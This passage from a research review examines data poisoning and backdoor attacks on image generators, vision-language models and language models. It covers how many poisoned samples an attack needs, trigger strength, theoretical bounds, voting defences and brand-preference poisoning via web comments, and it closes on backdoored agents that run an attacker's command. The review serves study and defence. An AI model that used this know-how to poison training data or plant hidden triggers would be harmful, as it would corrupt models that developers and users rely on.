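They also found what looks like an accidental backdoor, apparently created by 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions. The pictures all have the same caption and make up about 0.03% of the pairs they had. When they reconstructed a cake-like pattern from their model and placed it on unrelated photographs, the model matched 92% of them to the cake caption. A pattern reconstructed from another group's published model worked on 99%. To check whether the procedure would produce a strong pattern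 for any caption, they tried it twice with a caption about a great white shark. Those patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of images.

A low poison share can also make poisoned images easier for software to find. In a random batch, a poisoned image usually has no other poisoned image near it, so its embedding is far from its neighbours. Huang and colleagues used this to score every image, removed the most isolated 10% and retrained the model. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time, though two still succeeded 10% and 15% of the time. The scoring took about 15 minutes on four processors, but it requires a model already trained on the suspect data. It also worked less well with the second network.

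### Outweighing a single concept

Making a model draw a cat when someone asks for a dog is harder than planting a backdoor, because the training data include many correctly captioned dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied this attack on text-to-image models in *Nightshade*. They meant the attack to deter companies from training on artists' work without permission, and people downloaded their app 250,000 times in its first five days.

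Shan and colleagues argue that these models are vulnerable because of "concept sparsity", meaning that even a huge dataset contains relatively few images of any one thing. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Even "dog" appeared with only 0.1%. On this argument, an attacker who wants to change what the model draws for "dog" has to outweigh the clean images of dogs and closely related things, and the rest of the dataset offers little protection.

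The first attack used simple mislabelled image-text pairs against a model trained from scratch on 1 million pairs. It targeted 121 concepts, which had an average of 2,260 related clean images each. Human judges rated 82% of the attacked model's pictures as wrong with 500 poisoned samples, and 98% with 1,000. Five hundred samples are 0.05% of that dataset but about 18% of the images related to the concept. About 100 samples optimised for the attack, or about 4% of the related images, had a similar effect.

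Shan and colleagues then added clean images related to the target concept and measured how many optimised samples the attack needed for a 90% success rate. The number rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged about 2% of it. Adding these images corresponds to adding clips of drivers who brake in the flooded-road example. Souly and colleagues' near-constant count therefore does not extend to an attack that has to override what the model learns from clean data.

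However, the relationship is probably not strictly proportional. Two per cent of 2,260 images is about 45, but 50 optimised samples gave a success rate of only 70% to 80%. An attack may need a minimum number of poisoned samples no matter how rare the concept is, plus more as the amount of related clean data grows.

LAION-Aesthetic is 600 times as large as the dataset used to obtain the 2% figure. If that figure held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, the number of poisoned samples needed would depend heavily on the concept.

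| Concept | Related images in LAION-Aesthetic | 2% of those images |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| Night | 10.1 million | about 203,000 |

Even 203,000 samples would be only 0.03% of the dataset, so an attack can poison a tiny share of the data and still need far more than a few hundred samples.

### Clean images from earlier training

Developers often update an existing image generator instead of training a new one. Shan and colleagues took three models already trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept and trained them on another 100,000 image-text pairs. When the update included 750 simple poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, which suggests that the poison does not have to outweigh all the clean images from earlier training.

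The clean images in the update probably matter more than those in the pre-training set. If the concepts were as common in the update as in the pre-training set of 600 million pairs, the update contained only about 160 clean images of each, and the poisoned samples outnumbered them by more than four to one. Souly and colleagues similarly found that earlier training on clean text did little to protect a language model. For a developer who retrains on each new batch of recordings, the local share that matters may be that of the latest batch.

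Further training on clean data did not quickly undo the poisoning either. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model with 500 samples, then trained it on 200,000 additional clean pairs, few of which would have shown the poisoned concept. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

### Where a concept ends

Local share depends on which images count as the same concept, and concepts overlap. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled the model's pictures of puppies and huskies. With 100 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded on 85% of prompts for the target concept, 76% for its closest relatives, 22% for more distant ones and 5% for unrelated ones. Clean images of related things also protect the target. Across 15 objects, Shan and colleagues found that the number of images related in meaning to the object predicted an attack's success better than the number whose captions contained the exact word.

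Damaging the whole model took many more poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once with 100 samples each, for a total of 25,000, or about a fifth of the data used to update the model. The quality of its pictures fell below that of a generator from 2017, even for prompts that nobody had targeted. Similar damage to a model trained from scratch on 1 million pairs took 50,000 samples across 500 concepts, about 5% of its data. The number of samples doubled while their share of the data fell by three quarters, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that an attack needs either a fixed number or a fixed share of poisoned samples.

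Later attacks on image generators provide less evidence about small numbers of poisoned images. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that most of these attacks target fine-tuning or earlier stages of training, while some poison the models that write captions for training images. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) made a generator add a logo to its pictures without any trigger, but its main tests poisoned 25%, 50% or all of the training data.

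### Fifty samples in fine-tuning

Models that answer questions about images can be shifted with even fewer samples when the fine-tuning set is small. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type, on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus up to 200 poisoned ones, using each sample once. With 50 poisoned samples, the model mistook one politician for another more than 95% of the time and read a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel warning more than 80% of the time. Fifty is close to the number that Souly and colleagues needed to change GPT-3.5-turbo's language, but it is also 1.4% of the data. Because *Shadowcast* used only one size of clean dataset, its result is consistent with poisoning requiring either a fixed number of samples or a fixed share of the data.

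They also tried to change the opinions in the model's answers, for example by making it describe video games as good for children's physical health. The unpoisoned model already did so for about half of the test images. A success rate for this kind of attack means little unless we also know how often the unpoisoned model gives the same answer.

### What control of the images costs

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. An attacker who gains control of an address can therefore change its picture after the list is compiled. Carlini and colleagues estimated that control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M would cost $60. That is about 40 times as many images as their own attack on that dataset used. They found no signs that anyone had exploited this weakness, and six of the ten datasets they examined have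 since adopted checks that detect altered files. Controlling the pictures is less useful against a common concept, because the attacker can't change the captions. If the 0.01% were spread evenly over the dataset, it would include only 0.01% of the pictures captioned "dog", far below the 2% that Shan and colleagues' attack needed on average.

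## Why might a fixed number of samples be enough?

The arithmetic of a very small model shows why billions of clean samples may not cancel the effect of a few hundred poisoned ones if the clean samples never contain the trigger.

### One weight for the trigger

The following example is simpler than any real system. A classifier adds up evidence into a score and gives the correct answer if the score is negative or the attacker's answer if it is positive. An ordinary input scores −M, where the margin M measures the classifier's confidence. A weight, w, is added to the score only when the trigger is present, so a triggered input scores w − M. The weight starts at zero, and the attack works once w exceeds M.

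Clean samples never contain the trigger, so training on them leaves w exactly where it was. A poisoned sample contains the trigger and carries the attacker's answer. Under a common training rule, each exposure to a poisoned sample raises w by the learning rate η until the triggered score reaches +1, which leaves a small safety margin. At that point w equals M + 1, so

exposures needed = (M + 1)/η

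With M = 5 and η = 0.05, the attacker needs 120 exposures, and the answer flips after about 100 of them. The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. If training uses each sample once, 120 poisoned samples have the same effect among 1,000 clean ones (11% of the data) as among 10 million (0.0012%).

Clean data can still matter indirectly. If ten times as much of it made the model more likely to give its ordinary answers and raised M from 5 to 6, the attacker would need 140 exposures instead of 120. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted for Llama shows a similarly small increase, from 30 poisoned examples to 34 when clean data grows a hundredfold. The toy model is less accurate about the learning rate. It predicts that a rate 16 times as high would divide the number needed by 16, but for GPT-3.5-turbo the number fell only from 90 to 20.

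Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step to keep the model simple, which can make the share of poisoned samples matter even though no clean sample contains the trigger. Suppose that training on each sample, clean or poisoned, shrinks w by 0.001%. If one sample in 100 is poisoned, w still climbs past 6. If one in 10,000 is poisoned, w loses nearly 10% of its value between one poisoned sample and the next, and it levels off at about 0.5 however long training runs.

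A penalty on complexity can also block backdoors in real classifiers. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers under penalties of different strengths and gradually increased the weight of the poisoned samples to see how quickly each model learned the backdoor. Models learned it faster when the poison share was higher, the trigger was larger or the penalty was weaker. Under some settings, the classifiers stayed accurate on clean images and the backdoor failed, because it required a more complex rule than the penalty allowed. Many of these classifiers were small and trained on only 1,500 images. In the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, backdoors faded slowly under further clean training, so any similar pressure toward simpler models was probably weak over the span of an attack.

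### How many examples a trigger rule takes

The toy model depends on one particular training rule, but Manoj and Blum (2021) reached a similar result in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* for any learner that fits all of its training data, including the poisoned samples. Such a learner picks up both how to classify ordinary inputs and what to answer when the trigger is present, and it needs the poisoned samples only for the second.

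The number of examples needed to learn a rule depends on how rich a family of rules the learner is choosing from. Theorists often measure this with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Manoj and Blum proved that an attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of poisoned samples is at least a constant times

(V + log(1/δ))/ε

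where V is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. The clean set has to be large enough to teach the ordinary task, but beyond that its size plays no part. The poison can therefore become a vanishingly small fraction of the data.

The proof requires that the clean data leave at least one feature unused and that the trigger activate it. In the toy model, w is the weight on such a feature. Manoj and Blum measure the room for a backdoor by memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a model could attach any labels without changing its answers on ordinary data. A model with no memorization capacity can't hold a backdoor of this kind. A linear classifier has plenty when its data use only a small fraction of its input features, and an attacker can exploit that capacity without knowing what the clean data look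 like.

Manoj and Blum also considered a linear classifier that must separate the classes by a wide margin, attacked with a trigger smaller than that margin. In that setting, adding poisoned samples makes the attack easier to detect, because with enough of them no such classifier can fit all the training data.

The formula explains why the number of poisoned samples needed might not depend on the amount of clean data, but it does not explain a number as small as 250. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001. If the backdoor may fail on 10% of triggered inputs, with a 5% chance that an unlucky draw of samples makes it fail more often, the formula gives about 10,000 poisoned samples before multiplying by the unstated constant. The figure would be far larger for a network with billions of weights. Such bounds cover even the hardest rule in the family, while a typical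 backdoor uses one of the easiest.

For a particular backdoor, the complexity of its trigger rule is a better guide to how many poisoned samples it needs. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on labelled examples plants a trigger rule in a model, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples. An attacker who works only through the labels therefore needs at least as many examples as it takes to learn the rule. By the same reasoning, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training and recover the rule.

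To test how many samples a model needs to learn a trigger, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on triggers that required between one and ten strings to appear together. The training data included examples with only some of the strings, so a model that reacted to any one of them would make mistakes. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which the error on new inputs fell to 5%. This size rose with the number of strings required. Most of the experiments with low counts used single-word triggers, which correspond to the easiest case, where only one string is required.

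Another of Kaneko's experiments shows that the trigger rule can greatly affect how many samples are needed, even when the rule fits in one sentence. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger was that one secret position held a number of at least 512. With 10 triggered samples, the four models did no better than chance (50%). They reached 53% to 62% with 100 samples, 68% to 83% with 1,000, and 86% to 94% with 10,000. Sequences always made up a tenth of the training data, so the share stayed fixed while the count rose a thousandfold. If only the share mattered, the models should not have improved, but the larger datasets also gave them more training.

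For comparison, Kaneko used a trigger that depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, a kind of rule that this sort of training is known to learn badly. The backdoor failed at every sample size tested, with accuracy on new inputs staying between 48% and 52%. The models still classified 82% to 87% of their training samples correctly, so they had memorised many of the poisoned samples without learning the rule.

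In these experiments the model's response to the trigger was always the same short phrase. The results therefore show how hard it is to learn when to respond, but not how hard it is to learn the response itself. When Hu and colleagues poisoned agents using ordinary triggers and a difficult response, even 2,500 documents barely affected the agents.

### Stronger triggers in place of more samples

So far the trigger in the toy model has been either present or absent, but it could also vary in strength, as a patch on an image can be faint or vivid. If the trigger has strength s, each exposure moves w by η times s, and a triggered input then gains w times s. The number of exposures needed is therefore 120/s² instead of 120. Doubling the strength cuts it to 30, and at a strength of 11 a single exposure is enough.

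*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proved that one poisoned sample can be enough in more realistic models. Earlier proofs had assumed an attacker who knows every clean example or the exact distribution of the clean data. The attacker in this paper knows only a limit on how large the inputs can be, the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, the type of model and the range of its outputs. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the poisoned model. For networks with several layers, the attacker must also know a bound on how sharply the output can change near the poisoned sample.

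One poisoned sample stays sufficient as the dataset grows only because the attacker makes that sample larger. For a linear classifier, the size that guarantees success grows roughly as n × τ × R, where n is the number of training samples, τ measures how far the poison's direction overlaps with the clean data, and R is the size of the largest clean input. If τ is 0.01, the poisoned sample has to be about 10 times as large as the largest clean input in a dataset of 1,000 samples, and about 1,000 times as large in a dataset of 100,000.

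If the overlap is zero, the required size no longer depends on n. Peinemann and colleagues also proved that a linear model poisoned in this way gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. In tests on seven standard datasets, the attack always worked with samples far smaller than the theorem requires. They did not study whether a filter would catch the sample, and filters look for enormous outliers. Image data also limits the sample's size, because a pixel can't be brighter than white.

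In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that an attack's success depends on how the clean data are distributed, together with the poison share and the trigger's size and direction. If the clean data never vary in the trigger's direction, an arbitrarily weak trigger can work. Peinemann and colleagues object that this analysis defines success only up to a constant factor as the dataset grows, so an attack that counts as successful might still fail on many triggered inputs.

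### What feature learning changes

In most real data, the clean samples vary at least a little in almost every direction. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes this case using a model small enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction p of one class, moves those points a distance α in the trigger's direction and relabels them as the other class. Because the clean points also vary in that direction, they pull the model's response to the trigger towards zero, and the attack's effect depends on the proportion of poisoned samples rather than their number.

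Seddik and Seddik compared a plain linear classifier with one that can also learn a feature, so that it adapts both what it detects in the input and how much weight each detection gets.

- In the linear classifier, the poison tilts the weights towards the attacker's answer by an amount proportional to p × α. A triggered input lies a distance α in that direction, so the total effect is proportional to p × α².
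- The classifier with feature learning can build a detector for the trigger. The detector's weight is proportional to p × α², and it responds to the square of the distance, so the total effect is proportional to p × α⁴.

An attacker who uses less poison needs a stronger trigger to get the same effect. The required strength scales as p^(−1/2) in the linear classifier and as p^(−1/4) with feature learning.

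| Reduction in poison share | Trigger strength needed, linear | Trigger strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times less | 10 times stronger | about 3.2 times stronger |
| 10,000 times less | 100 times stronger | 10 times stronger |
| 1,000,000 times less | 1,000 times stronger | about 32 times stronger |

Modern neural networks, unlike linear models, learn features. An estimate based on a linear model would therefore greatly overstate how visible a trigger must be when only a small share of the data is poisoned. Training doesn't explicitly target the trigger, but when Seddik and Seddik let a classifier learn its own feature, that feature largely matched the trigger because this reduced the error on the poisoned samples.

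They present the result as the theoretical counterpart of Souly and colleagues' finding, but it explains only part of it. Feature learning makes the attack get harder more slowly as clean data is added, but it doesn't make the required number of samples constant. If a developer adds clean data until the poison share falls by a factor of 100, the attacker has to use a trigger 3.2 times as strong or plant 100 times as many samples. Across the 72 language models, the share fell by a factor of about 22 while the trigger stayed the same. On this theory, the largest model should have needed a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, unless the trigger was already stronger than necessary. It is also unclear what strength would mean for a word, which a document either contains or doesn't.

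The experiments that support the theory poisoned 1% to 36% of the training data, shares thousands of times higher than those in web-scale pre-training. On artificial data with 1% poison and a strong trigger, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with feature learning and 33% without it. With a weaker trigger and feature learning, it succeeded 30% of the time at 1% poison, 47% at 2% and 67% at 5%. These runs all used 10,000 training points, so the number of poisoned samples rose along with the share.

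### The lethal dose conjecture

In a different line of theory, the number of poisoned samples that the best possible defence could withstand does grow with the dataset. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider a single test input and a training set of N samples. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict that input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned samples, up to a constant factor.

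The intuition is that if N/n of the N samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples will contain one poisoned sample on average, so even the most efficient learner can't count on seeing only clean samples. The conjecture assumes a powerful attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove samples as well as add them.

Wang and colleagues proved the rule in several simplified settings. In one, the inputs are unrelated to each other, so a learner can only memorise them. With m possible inputs, the learner needs on the order of m clean samples to have seen any particular one, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning about one sample in m. They proved the same inverse relationship for classes that form round clouds of points. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that the conjecture is not tied to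 any one learning algorithm or dataset, and that averaging over test inputs extends it to attacks meant to reduce a model's overall performance.

A voting defence comes close to the limit. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes the majority answer. Each poisoned sample is in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose the developer has 100,000 samples and trains 100 models on 1,000 samples each. If 80 of the models give the right answer for some input and 20 agree on a wrong one, the attacker has to change about 30 votes, which takes at least 30 poisoned samples. With 10 million samples and the same 1,000 per model, there are 10,000 models, and the same 80-20 split withstands about 3,000 poisoned samples. The limit is 0.03% of the data in both cases, so the number of poisoned samples this learner can withstand grows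 in proportion to its dataset.

Wang and colleagues raised the limit by making better use of the data. They trained the voting models on altered copies of their images as well as the originals, so each model needed fewer samples and they could train more models. This doubled the number of poisoned samples that the vote provably tolerated on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tripled it on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, with no loss of accuracy.

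### Do the two views conflict?

The two lines of theory are compatible because they describe different learners. Souly and colleagues, like Manoj and Blum, studied a single model that tries to fit everything in its training set, and a fixed number of samples can be enough to backdoor such a model. The lethal dose conjecture limits how many poisoned samples the best defence could tolerate, and an ordinary model may fail with far fewer. In the example with 10 million samples, 250 poisoned ones might well backdoor a single model trained on all of the data, but they could change at most 250 of 10,000 votes.

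A good enough defence should therefore defeat an attack that needs only a fixed number of samples once the dataset is large enough. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that attacks can be defended against if the amount of poison grows more slowly than the dataset. The experiments on language models do not contradict this, because those models had no such defence.

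Voting is a practical defence only if a model trained on one part of the data is good enough by itself. A chatbot that needs most of the available text to be useful has an n close to N, so N/n is close to one and voting can tolerate almost no poisoned samples. A simple classifier may learn its task from a thousand examples, so voting can tolerate many more.

The conjecture also suggests that adding unrelated data doesn't protect a rare situation, even when the developer has the best defence available. In the hypothetical driving dataset, 1,000 of the 1,000,000 clips show a flooded road. If a learner needs about 20 of those to handle floods, it has to draw about 20,000 clips at random, so n is 20,000 and the limit, N/n, is 50. Adding nine million clips of dry motorway would raise N to ten million, but it would also make floods ten times rarer and raise n to 200,000, so the limit would still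 be 50. Adding flooded-road clips would raise the limit.

### Do larger models cancel the dilution?

The other explanation for the constant count is that larger models learn more from each example and so make up for the dilution. In the toy model, η would then grow with model size while something else, such as M, grows with the data.

There is good evidence that larger language models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bowen, Murphy and others that found this, and Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave models of three sizes identical data.

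The evidence that growth in model size hides a large dilution effect is weaker, at least for text. If it did, adding clean data while keeping model size fixed should clearly raise the number of poisoned samples needed. That number barely changed in either of Souly and colleagues' fixed-size tests, the pre-training runs with half and double the data and the Llama fine-tuning runs.

Images may be different, since Carlini and Terzis's backdoor with 75 poisoned images weakened as the dataset grew. This is likely because ordinary photographs contain edges and textures that partly resemble almost any patch, whereas ordinary text never contains a particular nonsense word. The clean photographs would then affect the trigger's weights, as the scattered points do in Seddik and Seddik's model. Settling the question would take training runs that independently vary model size, the amount of clean data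 and the number of poisoned samples, with many more than three values for the last.

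## When does the number needed rise, or the share decide after all?

A fixed number of poisoned samples was enough in the toy model because no clean sample contained the trigger. If clean samples also contain it, they lower the trigger's weight while poisoned samples raise it, and the poisoned share of the samples containing the trigger determines its final weight.

### Clean examples that contain the trigger

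Suppose the trigger is a scene that also occurs in ordinary recordings, and the training data include 20 poisoned and 180 clean examples of it. Instead of a single fixed answer, let the model now give the attacker's response with some probability p, as a language model does with every possible next token. Under the usual training rule for such models, each sample moves the trigger's weight w by the learning rate η times the gap between the model's probability and the recorded response. A poisoned example therefore raises w by η(1 − p), and a clean example of the scene lowers it by ηp. The weight stops moving, on average, when

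20 × η(1 − p) = 180 × ηp

which gives p = 20/200, or 10%. With k poisoned and m clean examples of the scene, p = k/(k + m), which is the local share.

The learning rate cancels out, and clean examples of other scenes don't appear in the equation. Longer training doesn't help the attacker either, because it increases exposure to poisoned and clean examples in the same proportion. To get the poisoned response half the time, the attacker needs as many poisoned examples as there are clean examples of the same scene. That means 180 here, or 1,800 if the developer collects ten times as many clean ones.

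The 10% applies to a model that picks its responses at random according to their probabilities. A model that always gives the most likely response would not give the poisoned one until the local share passed 50%.

This limit doesn't apply to invented trigger words, because m is zero. The balance point is then 100% for any number of poisoned examples, so the count rule holds again, and the attacker only needs enough exposures to push w most of the way there. An ordinary object such as an umbrella is still subject to the limit, because clean recordings show umbrellas together with the correct response, and a larger dataset usually contains more of these recordings.

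Some cases fall in between, because some ordinary words are much rarer than others. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four trigger words in film reviews, from "strong", the most common, to "vigorous", the rarest. At the same 5% poison share, the attack succeeded more often when the word was rarer in the clean reviews.

The limit also assumes that the model can't learn to distinguish the poisoned examples of the scene from the clean ones. If the 20 poisoned examples share a feature that the other 180 lack, the model can learn to give the response when that feature is present, and the local share among examples with the feature is 100%.

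### How closely trained models follow the local share

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the 50% case by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, the correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size. Most of the gap arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When both solutions had the same length, the correct one got 47% to 49%.

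Random errors had less effect than their share would suggest. The correct solution got 59% against them in the largest of these models, which had 86 million weights. Ordinary mistakes in a dataset may therefore partly cancel out, but an attacker's samples usually all teach the same thing. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception, and the correct solution got 56% against it. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

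*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found a similar balance in four larger models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the two averages were even closer in the other three models.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the local share. They took models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights that had already been through pre-training and trained them further on statements about 52 well-known facts, some true and some false. The models then gave false answers at these rates:

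| False statements among those about the facts | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither the true nor the false version. If we exclude those and use the midpoint of each range, about 10% of the remaining answers were false at a local share of 10%, and about 43% at a local share of 50%, both close to the toy model's predictions.

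All the runs had the same length, so a higher share of false statements also meant more of them. However, the training curves allow a rough comparison at equal counts. When every statement was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. The runs with 10% false statements lasted 12,000 steps, so they contained about as many false statements as 1,200 steps of the all-false runs, yet false answers stayed below 10%. The same amount of poison had much less effect when mixed with true statements about the same facts.

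The models had presumably seen the true answers many times in pre-training, but this did not protect them when the later data were mostly false. Nightshade's attacks on image generators had a similar result, which again suggests that the local share in the latest update matters.

### Clean examples that lack the trigger

Clean examples of the same scene without the trigger can have the opposite effect. *Homeopathic Learning* demonstrated this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7. The paper tested whether the patch would also make the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

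With the poison alone, it did so 10% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 61%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6%. In the poison alone, either the patch or the digit's shape could explain the label. The clean images of the same digits ruled out the shape, so the model learned to associate the label with the patch.

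The paper sums this up in a simple formula for how much of the attacker's behaviour the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean examples without the trigger, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), the formula gives a 3% rate of the behaviour for 5,000 poisoned examples used alone and 76% when they are mixed with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. This calculation imitates the German-language experiment described earlier, where the measured rates were 0% and 72%.

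More clean data can't push L above 1/(1 + c/n_p). This ceiling is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500, so the number of poisoned examples still limits the attack. The formula has no term for dilution, but in the experiments, adding clean data at very low poison shares weakened the backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

A developer can help protect a rare scene by adding examples that pair the trigger with the correct response, which weaken the attack. Adding similar examples without the trigger may strengthen it.

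### Damage to the whole model

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything competes with the clean data on every input. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, added gibberish or French translations to the training text of language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length. They measured the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, so 0.05 means perplexity was 5% higher.

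The increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poison share ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison gets rarer. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10 when a is 0.5, 100 when a is 1, and 10,000 when a is 2. Under this law, any amount of poison does some damage, and the attack does not start to work at a fixed number of samples.

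Smooth mathematical models of training predict an exponent of 2. A fully trained model sits at a minimum of the loss, and the poison moves its weights away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues fitted exponents that were not whole numbers, so some part of this explanation is wrong for language models.

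Their explanation starts from the fact that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in real data. A learner that limits their influence loses some of that information, while one that counts them fully gives the poison more influence. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, which produces a fractional exponent.

Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified learner that has to estimate many separate quantities. The result depends on how many clean examples bear on each quantity:

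- With only a few clean examples per quantity, one poisoned example can overwhelm them. The poison share determines how many of the quantities the attacker ruins, but not how badly. The exponent is q/(q + 2), where q is smaller when extreme examples are more common.
- With plenty of clean examples per quantity, they dilute the poison everywhere. The exponent is 2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the poison share a hundredfold would reduce the damage only tenfold. This case resembles a dataset with many kinds of rare situation and few recordings of each, where a low overall poison share is a poor guide to the damage to any one kind.

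The link from this learner to language models is still a hypothesis, in which the length of training acts as the limit on extreme examples because short training leaves some things barely learned. The measurements also show that the poison share isn't the only thing that matters. Both a and C changed during training while the share stayed the same, and at the end of training both were higher in larger models. Because each model had a training set of fixed length, a higher share always meant more poisoned text, so the power law relating damage to poison doesn't by itself rule out a role for the count.

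### A preference for one brand

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who posts comments on public web pages to make future models favour one company over another. They estimated that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page from a web crawl has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, because most pages have no comment section and filters remove most posted comments. At that rate, getting 250 comments into a dataset would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

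To measure the poison's effect, they trained models of five sizes from scratch, using about 40 tokens per weight. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They tested each model on pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised, and checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. In clean models, it was the one praising the attacker's choice 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, and how much of the shift at the highest share remained after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data.

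| Weights | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after fine-tuning | Shift retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, the amount of poison predicts the shift better than its share does. At a share of 0.001%, the largest model shifted nearly four times as much as the smallest, and its training data contained 20 times as much poison. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were trained on similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, and their shifts were also similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those shares, the two models were trained on about 2.6 and 2.8 million poisoned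 tokens and shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens did not shift the models equally. About 600,000 moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest by 11. Model size and clean data also grew together, as in Souly and colleagues' 72 models. If larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, that could mask some dilution by the extra clean data.

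Each run used only 40 different poisoned texts and repeated them to reach the chosen share, so the count that mattered was the number of exposures. The texts were short, probably around 50 tokens each, so 260,000 tokens would be about 5,000 exposures, or 130 per text.

This result seems to conflict with that of Churina and colleagues, in which true statements limited the poison's effect. The likely reason is that more of their clean text contradicted the poison. They put nine true statements next to each false one, but an ordinary web dataset probably contains few passages that directly compare Citroën with Renault, and those few won't all favour Renault, so adding more web text does little to counter the poison. The models' preference was also easier to shift here, because the clean models barely favoured either company. Even so, the shift levelled off at about 20 points, so the most heavily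 poisoned models still preferred the other company in more than a quarter of comparisons.

### What later training removes

Fine-tuning removed most of the preference, and more of it in larger models. At the highest share, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At 0.001%, the three smallest kept 60% to 66%, and the two largest kept 14% and 21%. The largest model kept a shift of 2 to 3 points at every share, so a hundredfold increase in poison before fine-tuning made almost no difference afterwards. With only 20 test pairs per pair of companies, differences of a point or two may be noise.

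Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size in their backdoored computer agents. As the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, the attack's success rate rose steeply with a trigger made of ordinary text, and from 2% to 4% to 10.5% with a trigger that does not occur in ordinary text. These rates are for 32 attempts per prompt. On a single attempt, the largest model ran the attacker's command 51% of the time with the first trigger and 2% of the time with the second.

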